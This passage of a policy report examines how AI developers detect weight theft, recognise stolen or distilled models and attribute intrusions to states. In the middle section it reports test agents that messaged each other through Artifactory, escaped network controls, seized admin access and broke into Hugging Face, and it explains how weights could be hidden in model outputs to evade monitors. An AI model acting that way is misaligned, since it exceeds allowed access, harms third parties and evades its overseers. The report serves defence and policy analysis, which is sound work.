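At the slowest speed, the full weights take 93 days to transfer, and a reduced copy takes no more than a week. Half of the espionage cases in Mandiant's sample went undiscovered for 122 days or more, which is long enough to take all the weights. A cap therefore needs an alarm that goes off early in the transfer.

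When Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments that hold its weights. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught. Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on staff computers and requires two people to authorise access to the weights. The two-person rule creates a useful record, because a thief using one stolen account has to ask somebody else for permission.

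Anthropic says in its accompanying report that the security measures protect weights against non-state attackers, and that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect. The company did not claim that the measures would stop a foreign intelligence service. The Cathedral break-in reached business systems, so it did not test the limits around the weights.

OpenAI tightened its limits on outbound traffic after the attack on Hugging Face. It says it is restricting connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations, and monitoring them for unusual volumes and signs of exfiltration. The attack had shown that an egress limit works only on the exits it covers. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which was there to bring software packages in and which OpenAI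 had not treated as an exit.

Limits and alarms based on data volume give source code almost no protection. A 20-megabyte code base can be sent out in under three minutes even on the slowest connection in the table, and it would use only 0.04% of RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month. Engineers also download code to their laptops every day, so a volume alarm sensitive enough to catch a theft would go off constantly.

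### Checking the model's answers for hidden weights

A strict cap is also impractical on the servers that answer customers, because they must send large amounts of data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, an average of about 93 megabits per second (the paper prints "Gb", but its arithmetic works only in bytes). An attacker who controlled those servers and could fill all of that traffic with weights would extract a terabyte in a day.

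A paper published in November 2025 describes a defence against an attacker who hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. It works because someone who has the weights, the customer's question and the seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) can predict the model's answer almost entirely. The developer logs each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted machine then reruns a random sample and compares the results with the logged answers.

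The rerun does not match the original answer perfectly even when nobody has interfered, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and this occasionally changes the next token. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding could have changed the choice at only about 2% of tokens. Their method scores how likely each token in the original answer is to result from normal rounding differences, and flags the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, an attacker can hide information only in token choices that rounding could plausibly explain, and the paper calculates an upper limit on how much information those choices could carry.

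For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a publicly available model with about 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise have sent. At that rate, a terabyte that might have left in one day would take over 200 days. The researchers expect real leaks to be even slower, because an attacker would struggle to reach the theoretical maximum.

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100 for this result, but its introduction gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If the rate applies to individual tokens, as the scoring method suggests, a million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false flags at the higher rate and 100 at the lower.

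The guarantee holds only if the logs can't be altered unnoticed, the checking machine is free of intruders, the attacker can't predict which answers that machine will rerun, and every outgoing message belongs to a logged question. Most importantly, the attacker must have no other way to get the weights out, so the method doesn't protect against an engineer who copies them to a laptop. The tests used 500 prompts and models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by leading developers' standards. The researchers say they don't yet know how much more an attacker could leak by choosing prompts for that purpose.

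Rinberg and colleagues left it to each developer to decide how many flags should trigger an investigation. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested the simplest rule, which raises the alarm at the first token in the most dangerous class. The alarm went off in at least 98% of the simulated streams of 250 honest answers, and it missed the weaker of the two simulated attacks every time. They chose this rule themselves, so the result does not quite refute the earlier paper, but it shows that per-token flags alone do not make a usable alarm.

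Their alternative builds up evidence across many answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by 1 + λ(A − q). Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not. The term q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much weight to give the latest answer. On honest traffic the score has no tendency to grow, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that it will ever reach 200 to 1 in 200. Allowing the same margin again for errors in estimating q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. (The real system averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious.)

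This did much better. When the attacker did not have the seeds, the monitor detected the leak in every simulated stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. An attacker who had the seeds was harder to catch. On one model the monitor detected every stream that leaked at 0.026 bits per token, but on another it detected none at 0.030. The 1% guarantee holds only while customers' questions and the developer's software stay similar to those used to set q, so the developer would have to recalibrate whenever either changed.

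At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is almost three years of output from the 1,000-gigabyte-a-day service. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent the loss of small secrets. Like egress limits, it protects weights because they are large, but keys and passwords are small enough to leak, just as code is small enough to get out under egress limits.

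Keri Warr, who co-wrote both papers, works at Anthropic. That suggests the company is interested in the approach, but not that it has deployed it.

### Why insider alarms are mostly false

Monitoring employees involves a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed thefts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 5,000 staff who each work 250 days a year. Its monitoring software assesses each person's activity once a day and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of honest days. One employee steals files on a single day, and the software has a 90% chance of detecting the theft.

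- Days to assess: 5,000 × 250 = 1,250,000
- False alarms in a year: 1,250,000 × 0.001 = 1,250
- Expected true alarms in a year: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real, even though the software is right about honest staff 99.9% of the time. One analyst could handle the five false alarms per working day if each took an hour to check. I worry more that after hearing a thousand innocent explanations, the analyst might believe the thief's too, as Google's investigators believed Ding's.

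Restricting access makes the alarms more useful, which is a good reason to do it even if the excluded staff are all trustworthy. If only 100 of the 5,000 staff can read the weights, the developer can run the weight alarm on those 100 alone. There would then be 25 false alarms a year, and if the thief were among the 100, about one alarm in 29 would be real.

Requiring two different warning signs before raising an alarm would also help, though less in practice than in theory. If both signs had the same error rates and were fully independent, false alarms across the whole staff would fall to about 1.25 a year, while the chance of catching the thief would fall only from 90% to 81%. But the signs would not be independent, because one innocent task can trigger both. An engineer moving a large project to a new server, for example, may work late, read unusual files and transfer a lot of data.

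Decoys avoid some of this problem. A developer can plant a file that looks like a checkpoint but nobody needs for their work, so almost any attempt to open it deserves attention. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A careful insider who already knows where the real weights are would not open a decoy, so decoys are probably better at catching outsiders who are still exploring the network.

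The 90% detection rate is the most doubtful number in the example. It applies only if the theft resembles something the software was designed to recognise. Ding's copying through the Notes app did not, so the true chance of catching him on any given day in 2022 may have been close to zero.

### The delay in noticing the Hugging Face attack

A real alarm helps only if someone understands it in time. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, without realising that its own agents were responsible. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to discover the activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and it made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. The case involved no foreign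 actor, but few security failures at AI developers have such a detailed public timeline.

OpenAI's report describes several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents in separate tests leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after Artifactory had failed, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

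Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the incident as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The relevant records existed and in two cases had set off an alert, but no one with the authority to stop the activity recognised how serious it was. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

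The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests from accounts inside OpenAI's own network, and it did not mention Hugging Face either. Staff made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. It took both companies' records to establish what had happened. A developer investigating stolen weights could face the same difficulty, because the thief may have left traces on someone else's servers.

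The two companies' logs were very informative once they knew what to look for. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions over four and a half days by matching its platform logs with logs the agents had left on another company's system. The figure covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the real total may be higher.

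The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Secrets like these can give access to model weights, so even if a log shows no access to the weights in July, someone could still steal them in October using a secret the developer failed to cancel.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim. This monitoring also applies only to AI agents, because a human intruder leaves no written reasoning to read.

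### What a clean log proves

A clean log is evidence against theft, and its strength depends on how likely a theft would have been to leave a trace. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has taken its weights. If its logs had a 90% chance of recording signs of such a theft and they contain none, the chance falls to about 1%.

Now suppose a theft was equally likely on any day of a 393-day intrusion, and the developer has perfect logs for only the last 90 days. If a theft occurred, those logs had a 23% chance of showing it, so finding nothing in them lowers the estimated probability of theft from 10% to about 8%. In both cases, the developer could truthfully tell Congress that it had found no evidence of access.

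For weights, a developer can get reasonably close to the stronger case. The files are large, few people need them, and the developer can log every key request and limit every known exit. If the logs are complete and nobody could have altered them, a clean record makes it unlikely that anyone took the full weights by a monitored route during the logging period. It does not cover a forgotten checkpoint or a theft before logging began. An outsider also might not be able to verify any of this.

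A clean log is much weaker evidence against theft for code than for weights, because a stolen copy of code is small and the download looks like ordinary work. A developer might be able to show that no unknown device downloaded its repositories in the past two years, but not that everyone who downloaded them with permission refrained from passing them on.

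## Can a stolen model be recognised once someone else is running it?

A developer whose logs show no sign of theft may still find that someone else has its model. How much it can prove depends on whether it can examine the suspect model's weights. If the weights are public, or if investigators have seized them, the developer can compare them directly with its own. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer can only send it questions and study the answers, which usually gives weaker evidence.

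### When the weights can be inspected

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the random numbers from which training starts. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Further training adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so unit 40 in a derived model still resembles unit 40 in its parent. Two models that started from separate random numbers have no such correspondence.

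Suppose a developer wants to compare its model with a suspect model of the same design. It measures how similar the two sets of weights are, position by position. It then shuffles the units of its own model to make 999 rearranged copies and measures how similar each copy is to the suspect. If k of the copies are at least as similar as the original, the result is:

p = (k + 1) / (999 + 1)

If the two companies trained their models independently, the original order is as likely as any of the 999 shuffled ones to be the most similar, a 1 in 1,000 chance. When no copy is as similar as the original, k is 0 and p = 1/1,000. When 400 copies are at least as similar, p is about 0.4 and the developer has no reason for suspicion.

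The p-value is the chance that independently trained models would produce a match at least this good, not the probability that the suspect's maker is innocent. A developer that ran the test on 2,000 unrelated models would expect about two p-values of 1/1,000 or lower by luck, so it would need a much smaller p-value before accusing anyone.

Zhu and colleagues obtained much smaller p-values with a faster version of the test, which pairs up the most similar units in two models and checks whether the partners sit in the same positions. They tried it on 21 public models built to the same seven-billion-parameter design, or 210 pairs of models. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was negligible, often below the smallest number the computer could store. The test detected the connection between Llemma and Meta's Llama 2 even though Llemma's developers had started from Llama 2 and trained it on a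 further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used in its original training.

A tiny p-value rules out independent training, but it doesn't show that the suspect model was stolen. Its maker may have had a lawful copy of the developer's model, or both companies may have started from the same public model. The developer's model could also derive from the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues say that their test cannot tell a common ancestor from direct descent.

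If a developer trained its model from scratch and never released the weights, a match has few innocent explanations, because only partners such as cloud companies would have lawful copies. A match would come close to proving that the weights had leaked, though it would not show who took them or when. The test should also detect a stolen checkpoint, because it comes from the same random starting weights as the finished model.

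Two models can be related without any theft, as with Miqu-70B, a Mistral model that leaked in 2024. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that it was not independent of Llama 2-70B, whereas a comparison of Llama 2-70B with Meta's later Llama 3.1-70B gave a p-value of 0.57, which is no evidence of dependence. Meta had published Llama 2, so Mistral could build on it without stealing anything. The leak of Miqu was a separate event that no comparison with Llama 2 could have revealed.

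A thief who knows about the basic test can defeat it by shuffling the units of the stolen copy, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a test that withstands this. In many language models each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The test pairs up the units of the original and suspect models by the signals from one set, then again by the signals from the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It also works when the two models have different designs.

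The test's results were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 on 141 independent pairs of models, as genuine p-values would be, and were almost zero on related pairs. The test has no mathematical guarantee, though. It still detected a model's origin when the researchers tried to hide it by retraining layers from scratch. But they replaced only part of one layer at a time, so a thief willing to retrain most of the model might escape detection.

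### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

A 2025 dispute showed how hard a less rigorous test is to interpret. On 30 June, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. ("MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model work on each token.) Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

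*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention weights, which govern how a model relates the words in a text to one another. Each layer has four matrices of these weights. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread, and traced how it changed from layer to layer. This gave each model four curves, which they compared with those of other models.

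The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the twelve models in the paper's main comparison, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves stayed almost the same in models that other developers had openly adapted from Qwen and Llama, which suggests that ordinary further training does not erase the pattern.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

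The paper's own figures are a reason for caution. Pairs of models within the Qwen family had correlations of 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models that share training methods and infrastructure. If shared methods alone can produce a correlation of 0.9, Pangu's 0.927 correlation with Qwen is not far outside the normal range. Some of those Qwen models may also share weights, which would weaken this objection. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, and the researchers could only guess at how Huawei might have switched tokenizers.

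The correlation has no p-value for common descent, and testing shuffled copies can't produce one. Shuffling changes the order of the numbers in a matrix but not their spread, so all 999 copies would give the same correlation as the original. A thief therefore can't evade the measure by shuffling, but the correlation can only be judged against a small set of other models. The paper also argues that the fingerprint is robust because it survived Huawei's training on 13 trillion tokens, but this assumes that Huawei copied the model, which the paper is trying to prove.

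Other evidence came from Huawei's published code, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost. Huawei said that it followed open-source licences. A company can reuse another's public code without using its weights, so the notice doesn't show whether Huawei copied Qwen's weights.

The accuser was also hard to assess. The paper lists six names, but TMTPost described its author as an unnamed person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. An archived copy remains.

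The similarity deserves an explanation, but it does not prove that Huawei copied Qwen. The tougher test from Zhu and colleagues would be a better check, and anyone can run it because both models are public. Even a clear match would not show that secret weights were stolen, since Alibaba had already put Qwen's online. The dispute would then be about credit, licence terms and whether Huawei had described its work honestly.

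### When only the answers are visible

Most commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, and a crude comparison of answers is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how far models differed in their predictions of the next token, and found that CodeLlama, which Meta derived from Llama 2, differed from it more than some independently trained models did. Further training can therefore make a model hard to recognise from its answers even when it can still be identified from its weights.

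*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model is derived from another. The test first measures how similar unrelated models are to each other, then identifies a model as derived only if its outputs resemble the source model's by more than that baseline. In a trial on over 600 models, 90–95% of those it identified as derived really were, and it found 80–90% of all the derived ones. The models had 30 million to 4 billion parameters, many times fewer than the leading commercial models.

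These rates would look worse in a search for stolen models. If half of the comparisons involved related models (an invented figure), the lower ends of both ranges would mean that the test finds 80 of every 100 related models and wrongly flags about 9 of every 100 unrelated ones. A developer that checked 1,000 suspects, 10 of which came from its model, would find 8 of them and wrongly flag about 88 others. Such a test is useful for choosing which models to investigate, but a match would not justify a public accusation.

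The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) give exact statistical results from a suspect model's text, but they need the original model's training data and either a great deal of text from the suspect model or a set of retrained models for comparison. *Stemma* (2026) describes a method that builds a fingerprint from the original model's scores for possible next tokens, which the developer has, and needs only written answers from the suspect model. The method assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect or filter the test questions, which a thief who expected testing would have good reason to do.

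A developer can also train its model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase. If a suspect model gives the same reply, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Yoon and colleagues warn that such planted fingerprints are hard to preserve through long further training. Ordinary text watermarks, which slightly alter how a model chooses its words, don't help identify a stolen copy because the thief controls how the copy chooses them.

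Sometimes an ordinary clue identifies a model better than statistics do. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding product Cursor, without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, an independent developer found an identifier in the product's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anysphere then confirmed it (House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). Kimi K2.5 was a public model, so this was a failure to disclose rather than a theft, and a careful thief would have changed the identifier.

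### Distillation makes models alike without theft of weights

Similar answers can also come from distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so it can pick up the original model's habits and skills without containing any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent for this reason. If two models' answers are suspiciously alike but their weights show no relation, distillation is a more likely explanation than stolen weights.

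A thief could hide the theft by distilling the stolen model: running it privately, collecting as many answers as they liked and training a fresh model on them. If the thief then published the new model, comparing its weights with the original's would show no match. This costs more than using the stolen copy directly, but the original developer would have no customer records of the distillation.

Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and that academics distil commercial models too. Chinese companies are accused of unauthorised distillation on a very large scale.

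According to written testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI sent the House select committee a memo on 12 February 2026 accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American capabilities. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning the accounts of suspected distillers, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated.

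Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after the memo, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic looked for large numbers of accounts sending near-identical requests aimed at the same narrow skill. It then worked out who was behind them from network addresses and other account data, not by testing the companies' models. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems.

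| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it sought | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers; coding; vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
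| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding; use of tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic said it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

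Request data that leads to named researchers is strong evidence if Anthropic read it correctly. However, the post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the totals. Anthropic also says that the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Separating the two must have taken some judgement. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the resulting models improved.

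The accusation became official on 23 April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

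The agencies' recommended signs of distillation resemble Anthropic's. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they include accounts that run day and night without the breaks a person would take, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and groups of accounts that act together. A busy legitimate customer running automated software could also show any of these signs. The agencies suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an innocent customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

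The advisory lists American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period had ended. R1 had come out months earlier, so the original version cannot have learned from GPT-5. The agencies may have had later versions in mind or combined several periods, but the error makes the list less reliable as evidence about any particular model.

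None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. The three companies Anthropic accused had also not answered its allegations when TechInformed covered them in February. The Chinese government responded through its embassy, which called the White House's claim in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

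Some of the doubts come from outside China. After the April memo, the security association ASIS International quoted an analyst named Qian, who said such beliefs were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". American companies face the same charge. Engadget notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that he had used OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

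Large-scale distillation probably took place, since Anthropic described the traffic in detail and the agencies reached a similar conclusion. But the evidence concerns customers who collected answers, and it doesn't support the claim that any of these companies had Claude's or GPT's weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published weights, so Anthropic and OpenAI could privately compare them with their own models' weights.

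### Models that nobody outside can test

All of these methods need either the suspect model's weights or its answers. A foreign intelligence agency that ran a stolen model on its own isolated computers would provide neither, and it would have little reason to release the model.

One partial exception is that the tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* can also be run on text without access to the model that produced it. If an agency used a stolen model to write propaganda, the model's developer could in principle test the published text. But the test would need a lot of text, and the developer could not prompt the model for more. If the agency used the model to write hacking tools or analyse intercepted messages, there might be no text to collect.

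A developer could therefore test every public model, find no match, and still not know whether a foreign government was running its weights.

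## Can a developer tell whether a foreign government was behind it?

Attribution means judging who carried out an intrusion and for whom. A developer can often learn something about the intruder from its own records, but it can rarely show by itself that a foreign state was responsible.

### From tools to secret intelligence

Investigators usually begin with the attacker's tools. A malicious program carries traces of the people who built it, such as reused code, language settings and working hours. The victim's own security team can examine these. But hackers sell, share and copy tools, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need malware.

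The next kind of evidence is the servers and addresses the attack came from. Google's threat researchers reported in February that groups linked to China often break in through devices at the edge of a network and use operational relay box (ORB) networks, according to California Insider's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*. ORB networks pass traffic through chains of rented servers and hacked routers. The victim sees only the last machine in the chain, which might be a home router in Ohio. Several groups can use the same network, so an address on it doesn't show which group was responsible.

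Investigators then compare the intrusion with earlier ones. If the same unusual program, server set-up and habits appeared in five previous break-ins, the same group probably carried out all six. A developer has seen only the attacks on itself, so it depends on security companies and government agencies for this comparison. The resulting attribution can be vague. Google and Mandiant tied the BRICKSTORM intrusions to groups with suspected links to China, but this did not show which Chinese organisation, if any, gave the orders.

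The choice of target helps narrow down the motive. An intruder who ignores payment details and searches for training code is unlikely to be after a ransom. But a Chinese ministry, a Chinese start-up and an American competitor would all want the same code.

Personal contacts and payments can connect a thief to a sponsor. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name to arrange for a GE Aviation engineer to lecture at a university in Nanjing, and paid him. The FBI found out and got the engineer to cooperate, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he came to meet the engineer. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage, among other charges. An employer might hear about such a lecture, but it can't search an employee's bank account or discover that the host is an intelligence officer.

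Most invitations of this kind are harmless, and China has issued them openly for decades. According to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, the Chinese government set out in 2006 to recruit 1,000 experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes through a programme called Project 111. An employee's place on such a programme is worth knowing about, but it does not prove theft.

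AI developers occasionally see their own products used in attempts to recruit spies. Anthropic reported in September that a Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to track Uyghurs who joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*.

Secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages or reports from informants inside a foreign service, is often the only evidence that an official ordered an operation. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an important source of such intelligence, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners overseas. In *25 Years After 9/11*, his written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Jones said that Section 702 had helped convict Russian and Chinese spies. He added that the law had lapsed on 12 June 2026, leaving the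 agencies' legal position unclear, although existing court certifications might let collection continue for a time.

| Evidence | What a developer can see | What it usually needs others for |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Malware and commands on its own machines | Knowledge of who else uses them |
| Infrastructure | The last address in the chain | Records from the machines behind it |
| Earlier operations | Past attacks on itself | Comparison across many victims |
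| Choice of target | Which files the intruder looked for | What a foreign service had asked its hackers to find |
| Contacts and payments | Work messages, travel and jobs that staff declare | Bank records, private messages, the contact's real identity |
| Secret intelligence | Nothing, unless a government shares it | Intercepts and informants |

These clues are weaker evidence together than they appear if they share a source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators start with even odds that a particular state group was responsible. The malware and the servers are each four times as likely to appear if the group did it as if someone else did, and the choice of target is twice as likely. If the clues are independent, the combined odds are 32 to 1, or 97%. But if one supplier sells the malware and the servers together to many customers, the servers add no further evidence. The odds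 fall to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the chance of accusing the wrong group rises from 3% to 11%.

### What "likely" means in an accusation

American intelligence agencies express such judgements using a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. "Likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certainly" 95–99%. Confidence, which can be low, moderate or high, describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. An agency could therefore judge with low confidence that a state was very likely responsible if its only evidence came from one informant whose account it could not check.

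The difference matters when reading the September advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The agencies called the Chinese companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*), but said only that the state was "likely" aware of the campaigns. If they used the word in the directive's sense, they left at least a one-in-five chance that the government did not know. Saying that a government knew about a campaign is also a much weaker claim than saying that it directed one.

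China's embassy rejected that advisory and the White House's similar accusation in April. These denials are weak evidence either way, because an embassy would probably issue the same statement whether or not its government was involved.

Even a government that is sure who was responsible may not say so. Jones testified that governments are often cautious about attributing covert activity because they fear escalation or want to protect their sources. So the FBI could know who broke into a developer's systems while the developer truthfully tells Congress that it doesn't know.

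A developer with only its own records should claim only what they support. It might say that the intrusion resembled the work of a group that Mandiant has linked to China. To say that China stole its weights, it would need to rule out other users of the same tools and show that the group was working for the state. Jones lists private security companies among the organisations involved in China's covert activity, so a group that works for the government may also work for paying clients.

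### When the suspect is an employee

When an insider takes the files, the developer often knows who did it and has to find out why. The American Economic Espionage Act of 1996 has two separate offences, depending on the reason for the theft.

| What prosecutors must prove | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly taking, copying or passing on a trade secret without permission | The same |
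| The intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, who must stand to gain economically | A foreign government, a body it substantially controls, or its agent |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew it would result | Not required |
| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum prison term for each count | 10 years | 15 years |

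Proof of copying is much of what prosecutors need for the first offence. For the second, they must also prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign state or knew that the theft would do so. They don't have to show that any official asked for the secret or received it. A volunteer who steals files hoping to please a ministry could be guilty even if the ministry has never heard of him. A conviction for economic espionage therefore doesn't establish that a government directed the theft, nor does an acquittal rule out government involvement.

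Linwei Ding's case depended on this extra element, which the jury found proved and the judge did not. Public descriptions of the case are often less careful. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* summarised Senate testimony as saying that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets "for China" and used them to build a company. The company was a private business, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding stole the secrets for China.

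Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also drew an early conclusion about the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer who denies planting a recording device. Days after the arrest became public, Clayton said the incident showed how far people would go to "try and supplant our leadership" in AI, Frudd reported. Clayton may have intelligence that the court has not seen. But prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, which doesn't require them to show that he acted for anyone else.

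### How much help do AI developers get?

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was not doing enough to protect AI companies from spies. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of how threats have changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001 (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". He argued that counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, needed rethinking because the government no longer holds all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking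 Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said AI could help detect human spies by enabling new kinds of analysis.

The fourth witness, Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, said that many individual states were poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying. His written testimony described federal intelligence work as too fragmented and short of resources.

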